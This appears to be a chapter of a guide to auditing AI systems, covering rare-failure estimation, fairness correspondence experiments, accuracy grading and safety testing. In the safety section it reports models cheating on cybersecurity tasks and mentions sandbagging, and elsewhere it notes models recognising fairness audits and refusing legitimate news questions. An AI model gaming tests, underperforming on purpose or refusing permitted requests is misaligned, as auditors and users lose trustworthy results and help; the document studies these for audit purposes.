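An auditor can make failures more common during testing and still estimate their natural rate, if the auditor knows how much more likely each failure has become. Angell and colleagues altered models' internal activity to make harmful replies more common, then gave each harmful reply less weight to compensate. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a certain reply, that reply counts as a thousandth of a failure. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. However, the method requires the model's weights, and Parulekar and Liu (2026) warn in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that estimates of the rarest events can collapse to zero or be consistently too high or too low.

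Each estimate also applies to only one wording of a request. When Angell and colleagues tried 25 innocent rewordings of a request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful reply rose from about one in a million for the original to 19% for the worst rewording.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from a small set of requests to a much larger one. They estimate each request's probability of producing a harmful reply, fit a curve to the ten highest probabilities, and extend it. For example, if the riskiest request in 100 has a probability of 0.1% ($10^{-3}$) and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 1% ($10^{-2}$), the tenfold increase in requests has moved the exponent a third of the way to zero. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the riskiest request in 10,000 would have a probability of about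 4.6% ($10^{-1.33}$), and the riskiest in 100,000 about 13%.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast how risky the riskiest of 90,000 would be, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, 72% were that close, and about a third were too low. Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is easier to calculate than the probability of any harmful answer.

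The method assumes that later requests come from the same distribution as the tested ones, which may not hold if attackers adapt to the model's defences. It also assumes the curve keeps its shape. Jones and colleagues checked this only up to a thousandfold increase, so forecasting from a thousand requests to a billion would go far beyond what they tested.

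## Testing for fairness

Fairness is easiest to test when a model makes or advises on a decision about a person, because the auditor can count the outcomes. Suppose a bank's loan assistant approves a smaller share of women than of men. The auditor doesn't know whether the assistant is responding to the applicant's sex or to other differences between the applications. A correspondence experiment, which submits cases that are identical except for a signal of group membership, can separate the two explanations. Social scientists have used the method on employers for decades.

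In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) applied this method to language models. They obtained 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district and had models rate each applicant from 1 to 5. Before the experiment, they calculated GPT-3.5's adverse impact ratios on the real applications and found that these depended on the cut-off. Black and Hispanic applicants did better than white applicants if only a 5 counted as success, but worse if a 4 also counted. The estimates were imprecise and the groups might have differed in qualifications, so the ratios could not show whether the model was biased.

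### Running a correspondence experiment

The auditor first chooses a signal, most often a name. Gaebler and colleagues made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four races and two genders. They drew names from North Carolina voter records, using 20 for each group, and changed titles and pronouns to match. Names can also suggest income or education, so using many of them is safer.

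The next step is to check that the model identifies the intended group from the signal. When Gaebler and colleagues asked the models to state each applicant's race and gender, the answers matched the intended group more than 90% of the time in most cases. The check failed for white applicants in *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), which signalled race on 2,484 résumés through names and affiliations. Models recognised the Black, Asian, Hispanic and Arab versions at least 98% of the time, but the white versions only 8% of the time, mostly because they answered that they couldn't tell. A gap between Black and white versions in that study may therefore be a gap between Black applicants and applicants of unknown race.

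A fairness test that compares male and female versions has to keep everything else the same. But Keita and colleagues also varied the descriptions, using ones such as "technical lead" for the male versions and "people manager" for the female versions. The models estimated salaries 1% to 2.8% higher for the male versions. A follow-up that varied the descriptions separately from the names, titles and pronouns found that the names, titles and pronouns explained at most about three fifths of the gap, and the descriptions explained the rest.

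The auditor then compares the outcomes within each pair. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications each and asked whether to invite each applicant to a phone interview. Pairs in which both versions get the same answer reveal no difference, so the test uses only the others. The oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, favoured the white name in 953 pairs and the Black name in 443. The difference of 510 pairs is a gap of 2.12 percentage points. McNemar's test measures how surprising such a split would be if race made no difference:

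$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|953 - 443| - 1)^2}{953 + 443} \approx 186$$

Anything above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

Finally, the auditor sets a stricter significance threshold to allow for the number of comparisons. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.36% for 14 models. Two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, had statistically significant gaps before this correction but not after.

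### What these experiments have found

Gaebler and colleagues found that most of the eight models they tested rated women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than white applicants. For GPT-3.5, the pattern persisted when they reworded the instructions, removed the interview transcripts, or replaced the district with a mostly white one.

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024) found a gap in the opposite direction in lending. The researchers made six versions of each of 1,000 real US mortgage applications, combining two races with three credit scores. GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often when the application described the borrower as Black instead of white. This gap was equivalent to lowering a white applicant's credit score by about 120 points. When the researchers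 signalled race only through names, the gap fell to 1.3 percentage points. That figure is probably more relevant to a bank, which is unlikely to state an applicant's race in its instructions to a model.

Tests of newer models have produced different results. Gao and colleagues found that every model in their study released since 2024 either had no significant racial gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3 percentage points. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of its 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. For yes-or-no hiring decisions, the estimated gap between Black and white applicants was 0.2 percentage points, and the data ruled out a gap much larger than 0.5 points.

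A null result is only useful if the test could have found a bias. Vohra and Ravikiran checked this by planting disparities of known size in the triage rankings. They measured a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 but could not reliably detect disparities of 0.10 or less. Their ranking results therefore do not rule out small biases, especially in lending and triage.

They also found that models recognise obvious audits. When a request contained four identical applications under different names, the models ranked all four equally every time. When asked what such a request was for, the models usually described it as a fairness or bias test. But they also tied applications that differed only in a hobby, so the ties may reflect the identical content rather than recognition of a test. Vohra and Ravikiran got usable rankings by mixing stronger and weaker applications and balancing the names across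 many requests. An auditor who uses rankings should also rotate the order of the candidates, because being listed first helped a candidate about as much as belonging to any group did.

Smaller open models can still show large gaps. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) reports an audit of four such models that used real mortgage applications, with the racial makeup of the neighbourhood as the signal. Three denied applications from minority neighbourhoods significantly more often than financially identical ones from white neighbourhoods, by up to 20.6 percentage points. The stated reasons for denial also differed between the two kinds of neighbourhood, including how often they were "Other", which is vague and hard for an applicant to contest. Auditors should therefore compare the stated reasons as well as the decisions.

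The two mortgage studies also differ on whether telling the model to avoid bias works. Telling GPT-4 Turbo to "use no bias" eliminated the approval gap in Bowen and colleagues' experiment and reduced the gap in interest rates by about 60%. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, similar instructions did not reliably help and sometimes made the gap worse. A bank that adds such an instruction to its loan assistant should rerun the experiment to check whether the gap shrinks.

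These studies differ in their models, tasks and signals, so they can't establish which difference explains their conflicting results. Results conflicted even for GPT-3.5, which favoured Black applicants in Gaebler and colleagues' study and white applicants in Gao and colleagues'. The bank's auditor can't rely on any of these studies to predict how the loan assistant will behave.

### When two measures disagree

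A system that removes applicants' names will pass any test that changes only names, but it may still treat groups differently because of other information in the file. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious signals, the adverse impact ratios barely changed, and a simple statistical model could still predict race and gender from the remaining text.

Whether the remaining gap is unfair depends on the measure. In slides on the mortgage study, Bowen, Price and colleagues (2026) report the interest rates GPT-4 Turbo suggested for 1,000 real loans:

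| How much higher the rates were for Black borrowers | Race hidden | Race stated |
|---|---|---|
| Before adjustment | 0.30 percentage points | 0.68 percentage points |
| After adjusting for credit score, debt-to-income ratio and loan-to-value ratio | 0.06 percentage points (not significant) | 0.43 percentage points |

With race hidden, the model fails a test that requires equal average rates but passes one that requires equal rates for borrowers with similar credit. With race stated, it fails both. Both tests are reasonable. The second relies on the assumption that credit scores and the other two factors are fair measures of risk. Relman Colfax avoided that assumption when it first compared groups in the Upstart audit. Lenders had already approved all 1,000 loans, so the table provides no evidence about people they refused.

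Sometimes a lender can't legally satisfy both measures. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) describes an audit of a US online lender whose risk model was miscalibrated, meaning its predictions did not match real risk. Including race and gender in the model would have corrected this, but US fair-lending law forbids it. The auditor and the lender should therefore take legal advice before choosing a measure.

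### Estimating a gap with fewer queries

Measuring gaps for many groups takes many queries. BAFA, the query-saving method of Hartmann and colleagues described earlier, measures the gap as the difference in AUROC between two groups.

BAFA's two small stand-in models give the largest and smallest gaps that fit the answers so far. If these are 0.12 and 0.02, the estimate is the midpoint, 0.07, plus or minus 0.05. BAFA keeps querying the cases where the stand-ins disagree most until this range is narrow enough.

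BAFA reduces the number of queries most when the auditor needs a precise answer. On a hate-speech classifier that the researchers had deliberately biased, it needed 144 queries to bring the average error below 0.02, compared with 5,956 for stratified sampling. To get below 0.05, it needed 80 instead of 452. On GPT-4.1-mini, getting below 0.05 took 148 queries instead of 212, and BAFA did worse than simple sampling for roughly the first 100. GPT-4.1-mini's true gaps were only about 0.02 to 0.045, so an error of 0.02 could be as large as the gap.

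BAFA also has to retrain its stand-ins after every batch, which takes computing power that small independent groups may not have.

Hartmann and colleagues warn against treating the range as a certificate of fairness. It applies only to the chosen measure, the tested population and the time of the test, and a company could limit the audit to measures on which it does well. The range can also miss the true gap. It contained the gap more than 95% of the time for the hate-speech classifier but less often for GPT-4.1-mini, which the small stand-ins resembled less closely.

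### Pooling results from several auditors

Several auditors can also share the work. Banks, for example, can't easily give each other their applicants' files, but they can share counts. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) propose a scheme, AUDITOPUS, in which each auditor tests the model on its own cases and shares only the number of cases from each of two groups and how many in each group received a favourable decision. Adding up these counts gives the same gap between the groups' rates of favourable decisions that one auditor with all the cases would find. Averaging the auditors' separate gaps would not, because it would give an auditor who tested ten women as much weight as one who tested a thousand.

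An auditor secretly working for the provider could invent counts that make an unfair model look fair. Ignoring unusual results is a poor defence, since an honest auditor whose applicants differ from everyone else's will also report unusual results. AUDITOPUS instead collects counts in rounds and compares each auditor's new counts with that auditor's own earlier ones. Honest auditors draw from the same pool of cases each time, so their rates stay fairly stable. A dishonest auditor who keeps adjusting the figures to cancel out the honest ones will be less consistent. If new counts differ from the auditor's record by $S$ standard deviations, they receive a weight of

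$$w = \frac{1}{(1+S)^2}$$

A difference of one standard deviation reduces the weight to a quarter, and a difference of eight, the maximum score, reduces it to 1/81.

Biswas and colleagues tested this with 20 honest auditors and between one and 19 dishonest ones. They audited one model on three tasks: identifying nurses, physicians and teachers from short biographies. On each task, the gap between men and women exceeded the permitted 0.05. Without a defence against the dishonest auditors, the model passed as fair in 97% of audits. Using the median of the auditors' rates reduced this to 24%, and AUDITOPUS reduced it to 3%. All of AUDITOPUS's failures were on the teacher task, where the gap of 0.063 was closest to the limit. On that task, the model passed 20% of the time when 19 of the 39 auditors were dishonest.

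The scheme assumes that someone approves the auditors in advance, that the dishonest ones don't coordinate, and that the provider answers audit queries as it would any others. In the tests, every dishonest auditor adjusted their figures each round. An auditor who invented a set of rates and reported them every round would look consistent. Biswas and colleagues note that such an auditor could no longer respond to the others' results, but the invented rates could still distort the total.

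### Fairness in open-ended conversation

An auditor can test the bank's public adviser by posing as different users, asking the same question, and comparing the answers' quality, tone and use of stereotypes, and how often the model refuses. The auditor compares these because answering questions produces no approval rate.

In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, OpenAI researchers Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) tested their own company's models. They took the opening messages of real ChatGPT conversations and generated new replies as if the user had a different first name. They found no significant differences in the quality of the replies, such as accuracy or clarity, by gender or race.

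To test for stereotypes, another model compared pairs of replies. If the reply to Mary suggests nursing and the reply to John suggests medicine, the pair may reinforce a stereotype, but the difference may also be chance, because the model samples its answers. The researchers therefore subtracted the rate of reverse stereotypes, so if 3% of pairs fit the stereotype and 2.6% fit its reverse, the net rate is 0.4%. Harmful gender stereotypes appeared in fewer than 0.1% of pairs overall, but GPT-3.5 Turbo's average rating was above 2% when users asked for a story, which an auditor would have missed by reporting only the overall rate.

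Tone is harder to judge. Eloundou and colleagues used a model to look for features that differed between groups, such as simpler language, but human raters did not consistently agree with its judgments. Keita and colleagues used word lists instead and found that models' written recommendations described women as warmer and men as more assertive. Much of this difference came from the models repeating descriptions that the researchers had put in the résumés.

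Leaving refusals out of a fairness test can hide unequal treatment. In Bowen and colleagues' mortgage experiment, Claude 3 Opus gave a usable answer to nearly all requests about white borrowers but only 74% of those about Black borrowers. An approval rate calculated only from the usable answers would not show this difference.

The choice of judge matters most for stereotypes, because people disagree about what is harmful. Eloundou and colleagues compared the model's judgements with those of human raters, using equal numbers of men and women to rate gender stereotypes and a balance of racial groups to rate racial ones. Agreement was strong for gender but weaker for race, so their findings on race are less certain. Changing the name also can't detect unfairness caused by differences in how groups write or what they ask about. An auditor of the public adviser could test for this by having people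 from different groups write their own questions about the same loan.

### Do short bias tests predict realistic behaviour?

Many fairness benchmarks use short, artificial questions of a kind that few customers ask. In one, the model is given the sentence "The physician hired the secretary because she was overwhelmed with clients" and must say who "she" is. A model that does worse when the pronoun is "she" than when it is "he" may be relying on a stereotype about doctors.

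In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) compared three short tests, which they call "trick tests", with three more realistic tasks: writing bedtime stories, describing imaginary users of a product, and writing exercises for people learning English. They used all six to measure gender bias about occupations in seven models. The model that was least biased on the short tests was no more likely than a randomly chosen one to be the least biased on the realistic tasks.

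However, the realistic tasks also mostly failed to predict each other, so the problem may be that bias varies from task to task, not that short tests are especially bad. Seven models are also too few to detect a modest relationship, since a correlation would have to exceed about 0.75 to be statistically significant. Hartmann and colleagues also criticise artificial tests as unrealistic, but accept that they are useful for controlled comparisons. For example, the bank could use one as a quick check for changes after each update.

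A short test is still not good evidence about the bank's customers, because adding realistic detail can change a measured gap in either direction. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) reports that racial gaps in suggested mortgage rates were generally smaller when the prompt was fuller. But in a 2025 hiring study by Karvonen and Marks, which Keita and colleagues cite, anti-bias instructions stopped working once the researchers added realistic context, and gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared in favour of Black and female candidates. The bank's auditor should therefore test the assistant with the bank's own instructions and complete loan files, even if this means testing fewer groups.

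## Testing for accuracy

A test of accuracy needs a reference answer, which the auditor will count as correct. A correspondence experiment can do without one, since it can show that the bank's assistant treats Mary and John differently even if nobody knows which of them deserved the loan.

An auditor can check a summary of a loan file against the file itself. For advice to the public, someone has to write a reference answer, preferably before seeing any output, because a fluent answer can persuade a grader that it is right. *Clinical evaluation of AI Chatbots’ performance and safety for total parenteral nutrition* compared chatbots' plans for feeding critically ill patients intravenously with plans based on pharmacists' work. Nearly a quarter of the chatbots' plans raised a critical safety concern. The comparison also showed that the chatbots did much worse on electrolytes than on energy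 or protein. A general quality rating can't replace a reference answer. *Quality and Readability of Four AI Chatbots Answering Search-Derived Patient Questions* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) warns that differences in its quality scores don't establish that one chatbot is more factually accurate than another.

### Disputed, changing and partly true answers

Some questions have no agreed answer. For example, two financial advisers may disagree about whether a customer should build up savings before paying off a loan. The auditor can test a narrower claim, such as whether the advice follows a regulator's published guidance, or accept any answer that a qualified expert would defend. It is simpler to drop disputed questions, but they are often the hard ones, so the auditor should report how many were dropped and why.

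Facts also change, so each reference answer needs a date. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, graders judged each answer by the facts on the day the assistant gave it. An auditor of the bank's public adviser should save a dated copy of the bank's interest rates with every test.

An answer can be partly true. In May 2025, Copilot told a Dutch broadcaster that Francis was the current pope and also that he had died in April. Auditors therefore split answers into statements and check each one. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) describes this approach for legal tools that retrieve documents before answering. Graders check each statement against the retrieved text.

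The error rate for statements can be much lower than the rate for answers. If an answer contains ten statements and each has an independent 98% chance of being true, only 82% of answers will be free of errors ($0.98^{10}$). The auditor should report both rates and separate trivial errors from those that could mislead a customer. Checking statements one by one also misses omissions, because every sentence in a letter can be true and the letter can still leave out the deadline for an appeal. The grader therefore needs a list of what a complete answer must include.

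### Grading with two experts

The auditor draws the questions from a real use and removes anything from the answers that would identify which system produced them. At least two experts then grade the same statements independently.

Raw agreement between them can mislead when most statements are true, because even careless graders would often agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance,

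$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Suppose two experts grade 200 statements. They both pass 160 and both fail 16, and each fails 12 that the other passes, so they agree on 88%. But each fails 14%, so chance alone would produce agreement on $0.86^2 + 0.14^2$, or about 76%. Kappa is the agreement above chance (0.12) divided by the most that was possible (0.24), or 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The error rate is 8% if both experts must fail a statement and 20% if one is enough. A third expert can settle the 24 disputed statements, but the auditor should still publish the agreement between the first two.

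Graders can disagree widely about how many answers contain errors. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, three evaluators with different levels of experience looked for factual errors in ChatGPT's answers to 70 questions about medicines. They found errors in 33%, 46% and 56% of the answers. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that allows for more than two graders, was 0.49, which the researchers called insufficient. Yet all three preferred physicians' answers to ChatGPT's at least 97% of the time, so graders can agree on a ranking without agreeing on an error rate. The most experienced evaluator also found errors in 17% of the physicians' answers.

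Clear criteria probably help reviewers agree. In *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice*, five reviewers graded 300 answers about diabetic nerve pain using predefined criteria, including six guideline elements to look for in each answer. Their agreement scores were between 0.87 and 0.88.

### Counting refusals

Suppose two assistants each receive 1,000 questions. Assistant A answers all of them and gets 850 right. Assistant B refuses 300 and gets 665 of the other 700 right. B scores higher, by 95% to 85%, if the auditor counts only the questions answered, but A scores higher, by 85% to 66.5%, if refusals count as failures.

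Which one the bank should prefer depends on what errors and refusals cost. If an error costs $E$ and a refusal costs $R$, A's total cost is $150E$ and B's is $35E + 300R$. B is cheaper when an error costs more than about 2.6 times as much as a refusal. Here a refusal costs the bank $5, because the customer phones a member of staff instead:

| Questions about | Cost of an error | A's total cost | B's total cost |
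|---|---|---|---|
| Branch opening hours | $10 | $1,500 | $1,850 |
| Penalties for early repayment | $100 | $15,000 | $5,000 |

The auditor should also check how A did on the 300 questions that B refused. If A got 665 of the other 700 right, it got only 185 of these 300 right (62%). The bank could then do as well as B by having A refuse the same questions, if it could recognise them.

A test that gives no credit for admitting uncertainty rewards guessing, as OpenAI researchers argued in work that the EBU and BBC quote. They also cite NewsGuard, a company that tests chatbots on false news claims. NewsGuard found that chatbots declined to answer 31% of its questions in August 2024 and none a year later, and it attributed an increase in false answers to this change.

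A refusal can be correct when nobody knows the answer, and the reference answer should then be "we don't know". A companion toolkit from the EBU and BBC lists refusing a legitimate news question as a type of error. Copilot, for example, declined to tell Norway's public broadcaster about a doctor accused of abusing patients, one of the country's biggest news stories. The auditor should record both kinds of refusal separately from technical failures.

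### An audit of news answers

For the EBU and BBC study, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked four assistants the same 30 questions in 14 languages. The questions came from real audience searches, and the organisers did not choose them to be difficult. The broadcasters collected answers from the free versions of the assistants between May 24 and June 10, 2025, and 271 journalists graded 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

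Graders looked at accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and whether the assistant had added opinions of its own. An accuracy problem was "significant" if it could materially mislead the reader. Overall, 45% of answers had a significant problem of some kind, and 20% had one with accuracy, including the accuracy of quotations. The published counts give these rates by system:

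| Answers with a significant problem | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 36% | 37% | 76% | 30% |
| Sourcing | 24% | 15% | 72% | 15% |
| Factual accuracy, apart from quotations | 20% | 18% | 14% | 16% |
| Quotations (only answers containing them) | 11% | 4% | 20% | 11% |
| Missing context | 10% | 23% | 13% | 10% |

Gemini did worst overall but had the lowest rate of significant factual errors outside quotations. Most of its problems involved sourcing. In 42% of its answers, it linked to no specific page, and 54% contained attributions, such as "according to Radio France", that graders found wrong or could not verify. The broadcasters had started each question with a request to use their own material where possible, and the EBU and BBC suspect that this may have encouraged the behaviour. Few ordinary users would add that request, so Gemini's sourcing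 might be better in normal use.

The overall rate also depends heavily on the mix of questions. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant problem, compared with 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake. With only 30 questions, small differences between assistants are uncertain.

The study has other weaknesses. It reports no measure of agreement between graders, and each broadcaster graded only its own set of answers. DW's *AI chatbots fail at accurate news, major study reveals* (2025) gives the German broadcaster's own figure as 53%, but nobody can tell whether DW received worse answers or graded them more strictly. Staff rechecked every problem that graders marked as significant, which removes false alarms but does not find errors the graders missed. The broadcasters also compete with AI assistants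 for readers and are campaigning for tighter enforcement of the rules on these assistants. Blind grading stops a journalist from favouring one assistant, but not from being too strict with all four.

The companies said little about the findings. DW repeated OpenAI's statement, made to the BBC in February 2025 about an earlier study, that ChatGPT helps users find good content "through summaries, quotes, clear links, and attribution". Reuters asked the companies for comment, and its story in The Express Tribune (2025) relied on earlier statements. Google had said it welcomes feedback on Gemini, and OpenAI and Microsoft had said they were trying to reduce hallucinations. Perplexity claimed 93.9% factual accuracy for one of its research modes.

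In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in the first study to 37% in the second. However, the second study used free versions of products that the BBC had mostly tested in paid versions. It also probably included fewer fast-moving stories, on which assistants do worse, so part of the improvement may come from easier questions.

The tested models are now out of date. ChatGPT was running GPT-4o, which OpenAI had replaced as the default before the study came out, and Google has since replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash. The study does not name the models behind Copilot and Perplexity. The EBU does not appear to have repeated the study in 2026, and in July Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the 2025 figures.

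Chatbots can reject most false claims and still repeat some, which could explain why two smaller tests from August 2026 seem to conflict. NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had shelled, so a correct answer had to reject the premise. The chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than the search engines (Huo, 2026, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*). In the other test, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found that several models repeated false claims about wars, the royal family and AI-generated images.

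### An audit of health answers

HealthDay's *Chatbots Do Not Perform Well for Misinformation-Prone Health Topics* (2026) describes an audit that Nicholas Tiller and colleagues published in *BMJ Open*. In February 2025, they asked five chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek) ten questions each on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts independently rated all 250 answers, according to ScienceAlert.

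The experts rated 30% of the answers somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic. eWeek's *Grok Had Highest Share of ‘Highly Problematic’ Health Answers* lists faults that included departing from the scientific consensus and creating a false balance between scientific and unscientific claims. An answer could therefore be rated problematic without containing a false statement. Grok had the largest share of highly problematic answers, but there were only 50 answers per chatbot. If 10 of 50 answers are highly problematic, the true rate could plausibly be from 11% to 33%. The chatbots refused only two questions.

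The 49.6% total and the 45% in the news study measure different things. Patient Safety Learning's *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation* (2026) notes that Tiller and colleagues used an "adversarial-like" design, with questions meant to strain the models. Their result is therefore not an error rate for ordinary health questions.

None of the five companies appears to have responded publicly. All five have released newer models since the test, which took place 14 months before publication. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) finds the same problem in law, where studies are slow to appear and each covers particular tools at one point in time.

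A newer study, *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, tested four chatbots on a type of wrist injury, with 11 answers from each. Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash each gave four answers containing an inaccurate or misleading statement, while ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity gave none. However, a chatbot that makes errors in 24% of its answers would still have a 5% chance of giving 11 answers without one.

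### Checking the sources an answer cites

An auditor checking a citation first confirms that the source exists. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) counted a citation as a hallucination if its name or number matched no real law or precedent, or if the quoted content contradicted the original. Models hallucinated 14.8% of their references to laws and 66.9% of those to precedents. An average of the two rates would be of little use to a lawyer who mainly needs precedents.

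A system can avoid fabricating references by giving none. In *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*, the share of fabricated references ranged from 18% to 50% for ChatGPT-5.2 and from 10% to 58% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions. The EBU and BBC treated an answer without direct links as having a significant sourcing problem, but a fabrication rate doesn't count such answers. The auditor should therefore report missing references separately, as with refusals.

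Auditors next check whether the source supports the statement. When a Swiss broadcaster asked what China exports, ChatGPT gave many figures that were in neither of its two sources. A statement can also match its source and still be wrong, for example because the source is out of date. Copilot told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006.

Finally, the source has to suit the question. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a real citation is not enough in law, because the cited authority must support the claim for the relevant jurisdiction, date and court. For example, a real New York ruling might not help a borrower in Texas.

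### Leaked test questions

A model's training data may include the test questions and their answers, in which case a high score partly reflects memorization. The risk is greater with professional exams, because past papers and their answers are often online. The auditor can check for this by writing new questions and comparing the model's scores on the old and new ones. If a model scores 92% on an old exam and 80% on new questions that human candidates find equally hard, training on the old questions probably raised its score on them.

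The provider receives every question the auditor sends through its service, so the safest approach is to use new questions, keep them private and replace them for the next audit. The bank's recent loan files are a useful source of new questions if the bank has not already shared those files with the provider.

An assistant that searches the web can also find a published answer during the test. That is legitimate if the test is meant to assess the assistant as customers use it, but not if it is meant to assess what the model can answer without searching. A published answer doesn't guarantee a correct response, though. Full Fact asked its questions both before and after publishing its fact checks, and models gave misinformation both times.

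### Using models as graders

Journalists in the EBU and BBC study reported that checking a single answer could take several hours, so auditors have good reason to let a model do some of the checking. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested five models on 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs with citation errors inserted. GPT-5, working as an agent that could take several steps per excerpt, caught 84.4% of the errors, but its F1 score, which also counts false alarms, was only 55.0%. These figures imply that about 41% of its flags were correct. All five models struggled with subtle errors.

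A grader like this can help an auditor decide what a human expert should read first. But its raw error count would be about twice the true number, so the auditor would need to correct it for grader error, as described earlier. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5, and newer models may do better.

The experts' agreement with each other is the right benchmark for a model's agreement with them. If two experts reach a kappa of 0.50 and the model reaches 0.48 with each, the model agrees with them about as well as they agree with each other. The model may still be a poor substitute for a third expert if it comes from the same provider as the tested system, because both may have learned the same false facts.

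## Testing for safety

Safety is harder than accuracy to test with a single comparison, because harm can come from a person who misuses the system or from the system itself. Auditors need to assess separately whether the system can help someone cause serious harm, whether its safeguards prevent this, and whether it behaves acceptably when it acts on its own.

The model behind the bank's assistant may write a forged payslip good enough to fool the bank when its safeguards are off, but refuse 99% of requests for forged payslips when they are on. The auditor could not predict from either result whether the assistant would record a missing payslip as received if the bank let it complete loan files by itself.

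### Can the system help cause serious harm?

To test for a dangerous ability, the auditor names a harm and the kind of person who might attempt it, then breaks the harm into tasks that are safe to test. The auditor needs a version of the system with few safeguards. A comparison group without access to the system is also useful, because a search engine may already provide the same help.

A model that completes a task has the ability to do it, but when a model fails, the auditor can't tell whether it lacks the ability or the test didn't bring it out. Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's full ability, for example by giving it better tools or more time. Suppose a model solves 30% of a set of hacking tasks with a million tokens per task, and 50% with ten million. Both scores are lower limits on its ability, and an auditor who could afford only a million tokens per task would have reported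 30%.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in 2026 that raising budget caps on tests changes both the measured ability of AI agents and how fast that ability appears to grow. According to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026), AISI cautioned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". An auditor should therefore report the budget with every score and, if money allows, keep raising it until the score stops improving. Even then, better tools might raise the score further, or the model might be deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging.

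A test can also be too easy to show the limit of a model's abilities. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the newest models were starting to outgrow AISI's cyber tests. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of the tasks models could reliably complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and two later models beat that trend.

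A test score is a lower limit on a model's ability only if the model really did the tasks. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks and checked every run for cheating, such as searching the internet for a published solution. When they weren't told not to cheat, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average but solved only 26.1% of the tasks honestly. An earlier review by NIST found cheating in 0.3% of its logs for Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. The two results are hard to compare, because NIST used old data from other models and warned that its tool may have missed cases. But an auditor who hasn't read the transcripts shouldn't treat a pass as proof of ability.

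### A trial with novices

A model that answers biology questions well may still be little help to someone working in a laboratory. To measure that help directly, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading language models, and 76 to use the internet alone.

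Over eight weeks, the participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and attempted five laboratory tasks that together stand in for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, and the staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from. The main outcome, which the researchers registered in advance, was completing all three core tasks, one of which was growing cells.

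| Outcome | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell task, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The trial found no benefit from the models on its main outcome, but so few people succeeded that it could easily have missed one. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut success by three quarters or more than doubled it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

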